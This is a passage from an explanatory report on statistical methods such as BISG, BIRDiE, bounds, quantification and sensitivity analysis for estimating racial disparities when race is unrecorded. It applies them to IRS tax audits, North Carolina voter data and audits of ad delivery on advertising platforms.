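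Even a wide range of possible values can be enough to answer a practical question. Ramineni and colleagues also tested a model that predicts income from the UCI Adult data. They compared the rates of favourable predictions for women and men by dividing the women's rate by the men's. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Every ratio consistent with the data was below 0.8, so an auditor could flag possible discrimination without knowing the exact ratio.

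### Bracketing the gap in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. It audits about 0.54% of returns (Schofield, 2023, *Weekend Reads*). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it selects returns without regard to race.

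The range runs from the weighted estimate to the regression estimate, the two bounds introduced earlier. The true gap lies between them if two conditions hold on average:

- Among taxpayers with the same inferred probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers at least as often as others. The weighted estimate is then no larger than the true gap.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher inferred probability of being Black at least as often as those with a lower one. The regression estimate is then no smaller than the true gap.

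If both relationships are reversed, the upper estimate becomes the lower one and vice versa, but the true gap still lies between them. If only one is reversed, both estimates err in the same direction, so the true gap falls outside the range. The probabilities must also be calibrated.

Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* uses the 2023 version of the study and reports a difference of 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points between the audit rates of Black taxpayers and others. Combined with the ratios, this implies audit rates of about 1.2% for Black taxpayers and 0.4% for others at the lower end, and about 1.6% and 0.3% at the upper end.

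The range is much narrower than those Ramineni and colleagues found because the two conditions rule out most of the possibilities. Its relative width depends only on the quality of the probabilities. Without control variables, the weighted estimate equals the regression estimate multiplied by the share of the variation in group membership that the probabilities explain. The IRS figures imply a share of about 65%. If the probabilities explained only 16%, as neighbourhood does in the invented town, the upper estimate would be about six times the lower one.

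This also means that the two estimates always have the same sign, so the range can never include zero. The invented lender has no overall gap but favours group b within each neighbourhood. For this lender, the weighted estimate favours group a by 10 points and the regression estimate favours it by 63, so the method would report a large gap where there is none. An auditor therefore has to justify the two conditions before using the range as evidence of a gap.

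The conditions are plausible for tax audits. Two taxpayers with the same surname and neighbourhood can file very different returns, and the IRS chooses which returns to audit based on what they contain. The first condition holds if Black taxpayers more often file the kinds of return that the IRS audits. The second holds if such returns are also more common in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

### Using surnames to separate race from place

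McCartan and colleagues developed BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. It gives a single estimate of a disparity instead of a range. They assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. Within a place, surname is then related to the approval rate only through race, so surname can serve as what economists call an instrument.

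Suppose a tract has equal numbers of people named Halbrook and Winford. Of the Halbrooks, 80% are Black and the rest White, and the lender approves 52% of them. Of the Winfords, 20% are Black, and the lender approves 58%. If b and w are the approval rates for Black and White people in this tract, then

0.8b + 0.2w = 52%

0.2b + 0.8w = 58%

The solution is b = 50% and w = 60%, a gap of 10 points, whereas the weighted estimator would give 3.6 points. BIRDiE repeats this comparison within every area and averages the results, allowing for where each group lives. Comparing people from the same area stops differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods, which caused most of the errors in the mortgage data, from biasing the estimate.

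Real data have thousands of surnames and several racial groups, so there are many more equations than unknowns. Solving them separately for each small area can give impossible results, such as a negative approval rate. BIRDiE prevents this by keeping every rate between 0 and 100%, and its models can also share information between areas. It works in a loop:

1. Start with the BISG probabilities and estimate each racial group's approval rate in each area.
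2. Use those rates to update each person's probabilities. In the example, a rejected Halbrook goes from 80% to 83% likely to be Black, and an approved one to 77%.
3. Re-estimate the rates, and repeat until they stop changing.

With the updated probabilities, the ordinary weighted estimator gives the same answer as BIRDiE.

McCartan and colleagues tested the method on North Carolina's October 2022 voter file, measuring how much more likely Black voters were than White voters to register as Democrats.

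| Method | Black–White gap in Democratic registration |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| Weighted estimator | 16.8 points |
| Thresholded estimator | 26.5 points |
| BIRDiE | 48.8 points |

BIRDiE reduced the weighted estimator's error by about 85% (up to 84% in the paper's abstract), from 37.8 points to 5.8. However, party registration is a favourable test for BIRDiE. The weighted estimator does worst when Black and White neighbours have very different outcomes, and they vote very differently. Surnames also add little information about a voter's party once race and place are known. In the Paycheck Protection Program data, where the outcome was the type of lender, BIRDiE still gave the best estimate of the Black–White gap.

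The surname assumption fails if a loan officer reacts to names. Suppose the lender in the example approves 50% of Halbrooks and 60% of Winfords, whatever their race. The true gap is then 6 points. The weighted estimator gives exactly that figure because people with the same name and address have the same approval rate regardless of race, while BIRDiE gives 16.7 points. BIRDiE is therefore a poor choice when decision-makers can see names and an auditor suspects that they discriminate by name.

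Broad racial categories can also cause errors. Within the census category "Asian", people named Gupta tend to have higher incomes than the group as a whole, so their surname predicts both their race and their income. As a partial check, McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups by origin, such as names common among early or later European immigrants, and added those groups to the model. The estimated party registration rates changed by 1 point on average and by 3.6 points at most. So differences in origin probably don't explain most of BIRDiE's remaining error, and inaccurate BISG probabilities may be part of the cause.

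Any errors in the BISG probabilities carry over into BIRDiE's estimates. When the study population differs from the country as a whole, McCartan and colleagues recommend replacing the national racial shares in the BISG formula with the study population's shares, if the auditor knows or can estimate them.

They also applied BIRDiE to 17.1 million tax returns from 2019 and estimated that 10.6% of White filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black filers, 4.6% of Hispanic filers and about 12% of Asian filers. Differences in home ownership could explain the lower Black rate but not all of the lower Hispanic rate. As with the tax audits, nobody can check these figures against recorded race.

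### Estimating group shares without labelling people

A company that has self-reported race or sex for some people can use quantification methods, such as KDEy from the search experiments. These methods estimate a group's share of a sample without trying to label each person correctly.

Fabris and colleagues use quantification to measure demographic disparity. The company runs its model on a small auxiliary dataset that includes the sensitive attribute, and splits the records by the model's decision. It trains one estimator on the approved people and another on the rejected ones, then applies each to the corresponding part of the data it wants to audit. The approval rate for a group is

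(group's share of approved people × overall approval rate) ÷ group's share of everyone

Like separate error tables, separate estimators for approved and rejected people let the method account for errors that are related to the outcome.

The shares can be estimated by inverting an error table or by using a method called SLD, after its three inventors. SLD averages everyone's probabilities to estimate the group's share, adjusts each probability to fit that share, and repeats. For example, suppose a classifier learned from data that was half women and gives someone a 60% probability of being a woman. If only 20% of the people being audited are women, the adjusted probability is 27%.

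Fabris and colleagues compared the methods on three public datasets. In one test, they varied the share of men or of White people among those approved or rejected, from 0 to 100%, and kept the auxiliary data the same. The table gives the average error in the measured gap, in percentage points.

| Method | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) | Credit card customers (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded estimator | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 |
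| Weighted estimator | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Error-table inversion, from labels | 10.3 | 49.5 | 34.1 |
| Error-table inversion, from probabilities | 6.1 | 25.2 | 25.9 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

The attribute classifier here shared inputs with the audited model. This removes the weighted estimator's bias only if the classifier's probabilities are correct, and changing the mix of groups made them incorrect.

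Inversion from labels was little better than plain counting on the COMPAS data. Age and criminal record are weak predictors of a defendant's race, so r₁ and r₀ are probably close together, and dividing by their small difference magnifies every error. Even SLD's average errors of 17 and 19 points are larger than most gaps an auditor would want to measure. The test was severe, with true gaps as large as 90 points on the Adult data and only 500 approved and 500 rejected people in each sample.

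SLD and the inversion methods assume that only the mix of groups changes between the auxiliary data and the audited data. For example, approved women in the audited data must resemble approved women in the auxiliary data in every other respect. The estimates can be wrong if the auxiliary data come from a voluntary survey and the women who answer it have different jobs or incomes from those who do not.

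Fabris and colleagues also see a privacy advantage. Two of the methods they tested estimated the gap accurately but were poor at identifying which group each person belonged to, so a company would find them harder to misuse.

### Combining three weak labelling tools

An auditor who has no self-reported data but has several labelling tools can learn something about the tools' accuracy from how they agree with one another. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu et al.) uses three tools to estimate the error table and then inverts it.

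In the simplest case, every tool is right equally often for both groups. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, two tools agree on 68% of people, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. An auditor who sees 68% agreement can infer 80% accuracy, provided the tools are better than chance. When a tool's accuracy differs between groups, two tools don't give enough information, and the auditor needs the pattern of agreement among three.

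The tools' mistakes must be unrelated among people of the same true group. If the tools all inferred group from surnames and so made nearly the same mistakes, each could still be right 80% of the time while they agreed on 95% of people. The same calculation would then put their accuracy at 97%. With two groups of equal size and errors unrelated to the outcome, a true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 6 and corrected only to 6.3.

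Zhu and colleagues suggest checking the tools by testing whether their labels are statistically related. But tools that detect race at all will tend to agree because they are detecting the same thing. The assumption concerns their mistakes within each true group, which the auditor cannot see. Choosing tools with different inputs, such as surname, neighbourhood and photograph, is probably a better safeguard, though neighbours may share traits other than race that could still link the tools' mistakes.

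Zhu and colleagues tested the method on seven models that predict reoffending in the COMPAS data, using three tools that infer race from names and are right for 69% of people on average. The true demographic disparity was about 20 points, and the table shows each method's error as a percentage of it.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Hard labels, uncorrected | 41 to 51% |
| Weighted estimator | 58 to 67% |
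| Three tools, one error table for everyone | 11 to 31% |
| Three tools, a separate table for each prediction | 15 to 45% |

The single table usually did better here, although separate tables are better in principle because they account for errors related to the outcome. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the assumptions about the tools failed within the smaller sets of data. The correction still helped even though all three tools use names, so their errors were probably related to one another.

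The other test used photographs of celebrities and three gender classifiers, only one of which was real. The researchers simulated the other two and added random mistakes that fitted their assumptions. Under these conditions, separate tables worked well. With the test's most accurate labels, which were right for 82% of people, correcting with a single table increased the error in demographic disparity from 7% to 21%.

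### Testing how much error would change the conclusion

An auditor who cannot defend any of these assumptions can use sensitivity analysis to find how large the labelling errors would have to be to change the result. Wastvedt and colleagues apply it to true positive rates and similar measures.

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants who would repay, the probabilities of being Black added up to 130 among the approved and 70 among the rejected. The estimated gap was 8.75 points. Suppose the auditor trusts the total of 200 but thinks the 130 could be wrong by 10 people either way:

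| Black applicants among the approved | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 130 | 65% | 73.75% | 8.75 points |
| 140 | 70% | 72.5% | 2.5 points |

The auditor can report that White applicants do better throughout this range, but that the size of the gap is very uncertain. In the general method, the auditor chooses one range for the average error among approved applicants and another for rejected applicants. The auditor then repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data to account for sampling uncertainty.

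The reliability of the result depends on the chosen ranges. In simulations, Wastvedt and colleagues found that allowing errors of up to 2 percentage points covered the bias in moderate cases, while more extreme cases required 3 points. Less accurate probabilities required wider ranges.

The results of their osteoporosis study depended on how they assumed the errors related to the algorithm's mistakes. They tried average errors of up to 20% of each group's size. When they assumed no relationship, some racial differences in false positive rates remained even with large errors. When they assumed a perfect relationship, the ranges of false positive rates for all four racial groups overlapped at the 20% level.

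Wastvedt and colleagues also offer a simpler bound on the bias. An auditor can calculate it by comparing a group's inferred and true totals among, for example, the people who would repay. The bound is valid when the probabilities are too high among both approved and rejected applicants, or too low among both. The loan example does not meet this condition, and the bound is zero even though the estimated Black approval rate is 5 points too high.

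### Uncertainty in the race probabilities

Race probabilities are estimated from limited data, and an ordinary margin of error doesn't include the resulting uncertainty. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates*, propose a dual bootstrap to include it. A bootstrap recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. The dual version resamples both the people being audited and the data used to estimate the race probabilities.

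In simulations with a simple race model, Lu and colleagues checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true gap.

| People used to train the race model | People audited | Ordinary bootstrap | Dual bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 54% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 67% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 83% | 94% |

Auditing more people made the ordinary intervals less reliable. The intervals became narrower, but the errors in the race model stayed the same size.

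The Census Bureau does not publish the individual answers behind BISG's neighbourhood figures, so researchers cannot resample them. Lu and colleagues used the bureau's published measures of uncertainty to generate plausible alternative figures. Accounting for this uncertainty hardly changed the standard errors for White, Black, Hispanic or Asian people, because the census data cover so many people. The effect was larger in some states and for small groups, such as multiracial people and American Indians.

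Lu and colleagues conclude that bias is probably the main error in BISG estimates. They inferred this from how little the uncertainty in the probabilities mattered in their simulations, which assumed no bias. The party registration test supports their conclusion, because the weighted estimate was 38 points too low while its sampling error was almost too small to see on a graph. Sampling error mattered more than bias in Wastvedt and colleagues' smaller simulated audits, but for a large lender, a dual bootstrap would mostly put a precise margin of error around a biased estimate.

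The table compares the methods. All of them also need the outcome and the inputs for inferring race for each person being audited.

| Method | Extra data needed | Key assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-table inversion | Error rates for each group, preferably for each outcome | The rates apply to the people being audited, and a single table also requires independent error | One gap |
| Bounds from two datasets | Data linking race to names, addresses or other shared details | Both datasets describe the same population | A range, often very wide |
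| Weighted and regression estimates together | Calibrated probabilities | Both relationships between race, probability and outcome have the same sign | A range that never includes zero |
| BIRDiE | BISG probabilities | Surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and place | One gap, plus updated probabilities |
| Quantification | Self-reported group for a sample of people, with the model's decisions | Only the mix of groups differs between the sample and the audited data | One gap |
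| Three weak tools | Labels from three tools | The tools' mistakes are unrelated within each true group | One gap |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range for the errors, and each group's true share | The real errors fall within the range | A range |
| Dual bootstrap | The data behind the race probabilities, or measures of their uncertainty | The estimate has no bias | A margin of error |

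## Which corrections work in an advertising audit

Most of the methods in the previous section need a record of each person's outcome, which an outside auditor of an advertising platform never gets. The auditor chooses the list of people an ad may reach and knows each person's name, address and inferred race. After the ad runs, the platform returns only totals. In a basic paired-ad audit, the four useful totals are the number of viewers labelled Black and the number labelled White for each ad.

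A correction therefore has to work with totals, apply to a difference between two ads, and rely on an assumption that is plausible for ad delivery.

### What platforms report

Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns*, updated in June 2026, lists age, gender, country, region and local market among the ways an advertiser can split an ad's results, but not race. An auditor can still use location to stand for race, as Ali and colleagues did in North Carolina, but the market boundaries have changed. According to Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), Meta stopped reporting by Nielsen's television markets on June 22, 2026 and switched to Comscore Markets. An auditor has to redraw the audience lists to fit the new markets and turn on the market breakdown before the ads run.

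All the breakdowns are estimates. For the old breakdown by television market, Meta warned that it used a sample to calculate how many different people an ad reached, so markets with few viewers could be missing or have their counts scaled up to a power of two. It advised advertisers to also check impressions, the number of times the ad appeared.

Two other reports could replace the geographic coding, because they split results by lists that the advertiser uploads. Loomer describes Meta's version in *5. Breakdown by Audience Segments*, a guide for advertisers. It has three rows, "Engaged Audience", "Existing Customers" and "New Audience", and the advertiser's lists define two of them. Loomer notes in *Common Audience Segments Failures* that the segments affect only the reporting, not who sees the ad. But the breakdown works only for campaigns with a sales objective, so a job or housing ad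 would have to run as a sales campaign, which may change whom the algorithm targets.

Google's *About Audience reporting* describes a more flexible report that gives impressions for each audience segment, including segments built from an advertiser's customer lists. Google's "Observation" setting reports on a segment without restricting the ad to it, so an auditor could in principle track impressions for several lists within one ad. The auditor would first have to check that Google's terms allow lists sorted by inferred race.

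### The verdicts

An auditor could use some of the methods that don't work with the four counts by splitting the audience into more lists, one for each band of inferred probability, and getting a total for each list.

| Method | Runs on totals? | Suits two ads? | Is its assumption plausible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error table (the paired-ads correction) | Yes | Yes, if both ads get the same correction | Partly, since delivery must follow race and not neighbourhood | Use for the size of a skew, with local error rates |
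| Separate error tables for viewers and non-viewers | No | Yes | Yes | Needs volunteers or the platform's records |
| Weighted estimator | With band totals | Yes | No, since it assumes equal delivery to all races within a band | Use only as one end of a range |
| Regression on probabilities | With band totals | Yes | Partly, as for one error table | Use, preferably as the other end of the range |
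| BIRDiE | In a simpler form, with totals by surname and area | Yes | Mostly | Most promising, but needs a test |
| Bounds from two datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too wide to be useful |
| Quantification | With band totals | Yes | Partly, as for the regression | Adds little to the regression |
| Three labelling tools | Needs only the list | Yes | Doubtful | A fallback source of local error rates |
| Corrections for rankings | No, apart from those based on group shares | No | Depends on the ranking | Don't use |
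| Sensitivity analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the ranges are wide enough | Use in every audit |
| Dual bootstrap | In an adapted form | Yes | It covers chance but not bias | Use for the margin of error |

The bounds from two datasets are too wide to be useful here because ads reach so few people. Suppose an ad reaches 440 of the 7,500 people on a list that is 90% Black. The list includes 750 people of other races, so the totals are consistent with an audience that is anywhere from 0% to 100% Black.

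The three-tool method of Zhu and colleagues compares the labels that three tools give the same people. It needs no outcome data, so an auditor can apply it to the list before buying an ad. In a state that does not record race, that would give error rates for the audience being audited. But the tools all have to rely on the names and addresses in the voter file, so they probably share many mistakes, which leads the auditor to correct too little. If ad delivery does depend on race, the corrected skew is still likely to be closer to the truth than the uncorrected one.

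Most corrections for rankings need each person's position, but Meta does not break results down by an ad's average position in the news feed. The correction for exposure needs only group shares, but in an advertising audit it amounts to inverting an error table.

### Why error rates do not travel

The paired-ads correction depends on the false discovery rate (FDR) of each label. Suppose a method finds 65% of the Black people in a population and wrongly labels 6% of everyone else as Black, which is close to what BIFSG did in North Carolina. If q is the Black share of the population, then

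FDR of the label "Black" = 0.06 × (1 − q) ÷ [0.65 × q + 0.06 × (1 − q)]

The table applies this to four places. The third column gives the share of people not labelled Black who are in fact Black, and the last gives the attenuation factor, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates.

| Black share of residents | FDR of "Black" | Black people among the rest | Attenuation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
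| 30% | 18% | 14% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 27% | 9% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 45% | 4% | 0.51 |
| 5% | 64% | 2% | 0.34 |

The method is equally good at recognising Black people in all four places, yet the FDR rises from 18% to 64%. If an auditor measured the error rates in a place where 30% of residents are Black and applied them in a place where 10% are, a true skew of 6.5 points would become a corrected skew of about 4.8. Applying the rates from the 10% place to the 30% place would give about 8.8.

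Recalculating the FDR with the local Black share removes only part of the problem, because the 65% and the 6% can change too. Where few Black people live, BISG and BIFSG give fewer residents of any race a high enough probability to be labelled Black, so both figures tend to fall.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the auditor needs no error rates from elsewhere. A list of people labelled Black whose probabilities average 80% should be 80% Black, so its false discovery rate is 20%. But BISG was badly overconfident about the North Carolina voters that Imana and colleagues sampled. To improve calibration, an auditor can put the list's own racial shares into the BISG formula or use a method by Greengard and Gelman, mentioned in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, which adjusts the probabilities until they add up to every known total. The result is still worth checking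 in a state that records race, although calibration, like error rates, may not hold from one place to another.

### Bringing the probabilities back

The paired-ads correction uses hard labels because a person is either on a list or not. An auditor can instead sort the audience into bands of people with similar probabilities, put each band on its own list, get the number of viewers in each band, and fit a line through the delivery rates.

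Suppose an ad reaches Black people at rate x and everyone else at rate y, whatever band they are in. In a band where the average probability of being Black is p,

delivery rate = p × x + (1 − p) × y = y + (x − y) × p

The delivery rate therefore changes along a straight line, from y at p = 0 to x at p = 1. The auditor fits one line for each ad and compares the lines. This is the regression on probabilities from earlier sections, run on a few totals instead of thousands of individual records. With only two bands, it gives the same answer as solving the two equations of the paired-ads correction.

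In this example, the auditor has four lists of 7,500 people each. Two come from mostly White neighbourhoods and two from mostly Black ones, and within each neighbourhood the auditor has separated people by surname. The neutral ad reaches 6.5% of every list. The last two columns show two possible results for the other ad.

| Neighbourhood | Surnames more common among | Average probability of being Black | Reached, if delivery follows race | Reached, if delivery follows neighbourhood |
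|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly White | White people | 10% | 7.18% | 6.9% |
| Mostly White | Black people | 40% | 6.67% | 6.9% |
| Mostly Black | White people | 60% | 6.33% | 6.1% |
| Mostly Black | Black people | 90% | 5.82% | 6.1% |

If delivery follows race, the four rates lie on a line from 7.345% at p = 0 to 5.655% at p = 1. These endpoints are the rates in the earlier worked case, so the auditor recovers the true skew of 6.5 points.

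Fitting a line for each ad also deals with unequal match rates. Suppose the platform matches Black people on the lists to accounts only 72% as often as it matches others. The neutral ad then reaches 4.68% of listed Black people and 6.5% of others listed, while the second ad reaches 4.07% and 7.35%. Dividing the second ad's rates by the neutral ad's gives 0.87 for Black people and 1.13 for others, the same as with perfect matching, so the auditor doesn't need to know the match rates.

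### When one ad follows neighbourhoods

The line also depends on people of the same race having the same chance of seeing the ad in every band. The comparison mostly cancels effects that both ads share. For example, if people in mostly Black neighbourhoods spend less time online, both ads lose viewers there. But an effect specific to one ad can distort the result, as when the algorithm shows a luxury rental ad more often in wealthy areas.

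In the last column of the table below, the ad reaches 6.9% of people in mostly White neighbourhoods and 6.1% in mostly Black ones, regardless of race. Three quarters of the Black people on the lists live in the mostly Black neighbourhoods, so the ad reaches 6.3% of Black people and 6.7% of others, a true skew of 1.5 points. The table shows the skew, in points, that each method estimates from the totals.

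| | Delivery follows race | Delivery follows neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| True skew | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| One line through all four lists | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Weighted estimator on list totals | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Separate lines within each kind of neighbourhood | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Fitting a single line triples the estimated skew when delivery depends on neighbourhood. Using more bands does not prevent this error, because a neighbourhood effect that grows steadily with p also produces a straight line. An extra band in the middle reveals only effects that bend the line.

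The weighted estimator errs in the other direction. The two estimates form the kind of range that Elzayn and colleagues used for tax audits, and the true skew is at one end of it in both columns. If delivery follows both race and neighbourhood, and both push the ad away from Black people, the true skew is between the two estimates. As with the tax audits, the range can never include zero, so an auditor cannot use it to decide whether a skew exists.

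Separate lines give the right answer in both cases. The auditor solves for x and y within the mostly White neighbourhoods, does the same within the mostly Black ones, and averages the results, weighted by where each group lives. A difference between neighbourhoods then counts only to the extent that it affects one race more than the other. This requires both surname lists to draw equal numbers of people from each census tract. Otherwise people with typically Black surnames would tend to come from tracts with more Black residents, and the estimates would again include the neighbourhood effect.

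This is BIRDiE in its simplest form. The assumption is now that surname is unrelated to delivery among people of the same race in the same place. That seems reasonable for an algorithm that relies mostly on behaviour, and more reasonable than assuming that neighbourhood makes no difference. It could fail where surnames distinguish groups within a race, such as recent immigrants from Nigeria and families who have lived in North Carolina for generations.

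The evidence for the method comes from voters, not ads. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* tested a least-squares version on individual North Carolina voter records. With county-level data, it estimated the Black–White gap in party registration slightly less accurately than the full BIRDiE model, but far more accurately than weighting or hard labels. It needs many people in each area, which an auditor with lists of thousands would have. The surname assumption did not hold exactly for party registration, but after accounting for race and place, most correlations between surname group and party were only about 0.01. Neither that paper nor the work by Imana and colleagues tested bands on ad delivery, so the design needs a trial in a state with recorded race before anyone relies on it.

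Using separate lines also requires a larger audience than using a single line. With 30,000 people and a delivery rate of 6.5%, the skew's standard error from chance alone is about 2.7 points with a single line and 4.1 points with separate lines. An audit needs about 33,000 people with a single line, or about 73,000 with separate lines, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.5-point skew at the usual 5% significance threshold.

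Getting the totals may be the hardest step. They have to come from one ad, because with a separate ad for each list, the platform would spend each ad's budget within its own list and the lists would no longer compete for the same money. Meta's audience segments allow three lists, which is enough for a single line but not for the four-list design. With geographic coding, the auditor needs four sets of markets and has to rotate the lists through them so that each list appears once in each set, which turns a pair of ads into eight.

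### A margin of error for the corrected skew

With the usual test, the paired-ads correction raises false alarms in about a quarter of audits of neutral ads. An auditor can get an honest margin of error by resampling, much as in the dual bootstrap of Lu and colleagues:

1. Draw new delivery counts at random around the reported ones. A count of 976 typically moves by about 31.
2. Draw a new set of error rates by resampling the people in the validation data, whose race is on record.
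3. Correct both ads with the new error rates and calculate the skew.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the worked case, the corrected skew was 5.5 points with a true standard error of about 4.0. The 95% range therefore runs from about −2 to 13 points. Because this range includes zero, the result is much weaker evidence of skew than the original Z of 3.73.

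Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the delivery counts. Even with only 500 people per label in the validation data, the attenuation factor of 0.35 would be uncertain by about 8%, which would add less than half a point of error to the skew and hardly widen the range. But if the factor were close to zero, some of the resamples would involve dividing by almost zero, and the range would become enormous, accurately reflecting how little the auditor knows.

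Resampling does not account for the error introduced by using error rates measured in a different place. In the example of the two towns, borrowed error rates shrank the corrected skew by about a quarter, however many people the validation data included. A sensitivity analysis works better here. The two studies of North Carolina voters imply attenuation factors of 0.35 and 0.63, so if the measured skew is 2.2 points, the true skew could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 6.5 points, before allowing for chance.

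As the worked case showed, the correction does not make a skew easier to detect. If f is the attenuation factor, correcting the skew roughly divides it by f, and it divides the random variation by f as well:

(skew ÷ f) ÷ (standard error ÷ f) = skew ÷ standard error

An auditor should therefore test the uncorrected counts to decide whether a skew exists, and use the correction to estimate its size. Increasing the test's statistical power requires more viewers or better labels.

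### Larger audiences and higher cutoffs

Adding viewers is probably the cheapest improvement. An auditor who has records of viewers' race needs an audience of about 11,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 6.5-point skew in the worked case. An auditor who infers race with a 50% cutoff needs about 96,000.

A longer list also needs a larger budget, because in practice the budget limits how many people see each ad. Imana and colleagues instead assume that each ad reaches 6.5% of its audience, whatever the audience's size. They describe $50 per ad as typical. If $50 buys the 1,950 viewers in the worked case, the larger audit would cost about $160 per ad. That is affordable for a single pair, but the total becomes substantial in a study that tests dozens of pairs.

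Raising the cutoff from 50% to 70% lowered the share of White people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%. If the other error rates stayed the same, the attenuation factor would rise from 0.35 to about 0.45, and the auditor could detect the same skew with an audience more than a third smaller. But fewer people pass the higher cutoff, which can seriously limit an audit in a small state.

A higher cutoff also selects people from more segregated neighbourhoods, as it did in the mortgage data. If ad delivery partly follows neighbourhood, the skew among these people may be larger than in the whole population. A high cutoff may still be suitable for detecting a skew, but the measured size is harder to generalise. A larger audience doesn't cause this problem, but it doesn't remove a neighbourhood effect either, so the estimate becomes more precise while remaining biased.

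### Volunteers who report their own race

An auditor could recruit people who state their own race, then either upload a list of them as the audience for an ad or ask them to install software that records the ads they see. Imana and colleagues say that researchers have tried volunteer data, but that it is less widely used than voter files, which are cheaper and easier to get.

At the error rates in the worked case, about 3,500 volunteers would give the same chance of detecting a skew as 30,000 people whose race is inferred with BISG. Recruiting that many volunteers is still a large project, and those who agree to take part may use the platform differently from other users.

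A smaller panel could be more useful for checking the assumptions of a larger audit. If the software records individual ads, the auditor can compare Black volunteers whom BISG labels correctly with Black volunteers it labels White. If both groups see the same kinds of ads equally often, the errors are probably independent and the paired-ads correction is reasonable. If not, the auditor learns roughly how much neighbourhood matters. The auditor would need to pool many ads, because a few hundred volunteers would rarely see any particular one. The dual bootstrap also becomes less reliable at that scale. In Lu and colleagues' simulations with 100 people audited, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap 87 to 91% of the time.

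### Researcher access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to request the individual records that black-box audits lack. Article 40 lets "vetted" researchers request internal data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. These researchers must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). The risks covered include discrimination, according to a conference talk reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Platforms publish catalogues of the data they hold, but under the European Commission's detailed rules, these catalogues should not limit what researchers request.

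The process has been slow. It opened on October 28, 2025, and by May 20, 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but received no data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Regulators had met the platforms the day before to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes one team's application for TikTok data, filed the day the process opened. The Irish regulator rejected it in February 2026 because it fell short on five of seven points, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests and its plans for keeping the data secure. Two of the team's members had taken part in an earlier pilot of the process, so inexperience does not explain the rejection.

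A successful request could show who saw an ad, but not their race if the platform doesn't record it. Auditors would also struggle to infer race, because BISG relies on American census tables of surnames and neighbourhoods, and France, for example, prohibits collecting the data that an equivalent would need. The law concerns risks in the EU, so it is of little use for auditing housing ads in North Carolina. The law is more promising for audits by age and gender, which platforms already report in totals and could supply for individuals.

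### What the platform itself could use

A platform knows who saw each ad, so it can use almost every method that works for a lender. It can calculate a corrected delivery rate for each group and each ad, then take the difference between rates. It doesn't need hard labels, although according to Imana and colleagues, Meta's Variance Reduction System assigns them using BISG with a 50% cutoff.

Replacing labels with BISG weights could make matters worse, because a delivery algorithm that draws on everything Meta knows about its users may treat people with the same name and address differently. Weighting becomes appropriate if the race probabilities are based on all the information the algorithm uses. Only the platform can produce such probabilities. It could ask some users for their race and train a model to predict race from the same summaries of behaviour that guide delivery. The weighted estimator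 would then be nearly unbiased if the model's probabilities were right and users' time online and rival advertisers' bids added no further racial difference in delivery.

The obvious objection is that the platform would have built a powerful tool for guessing its users' race. Quantification avoids some of that risk because it can estimate the racial make-up of an ad's viewers with a method that classifies individuals poorly. Imana and colleagues also mention that Apple has analysed demographic data on users' own devices to avoid collecting it centrally. BIRDiE needs no new data about race. A platform could run it on individual records, where the surname assumption is as plausible as it is for an outside auditor.

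Whichever method the platform chooses, collecting self-reported answers from a sample of users would improve accuracy more than a better formula would. If 1% of users answered, an ad with 2,000 viewers would reach only about 20 of them, too few to measure that ad's skew directly. But 1,000 such ads would together have about 20,000 viewings by people of known race. The platform could use those viewings to estimate separate error tables for viewers and non-viewers of each type of ad, and to test whether the errors are related to delivery. It would still have to allow for differences between users who answer and those who do not.
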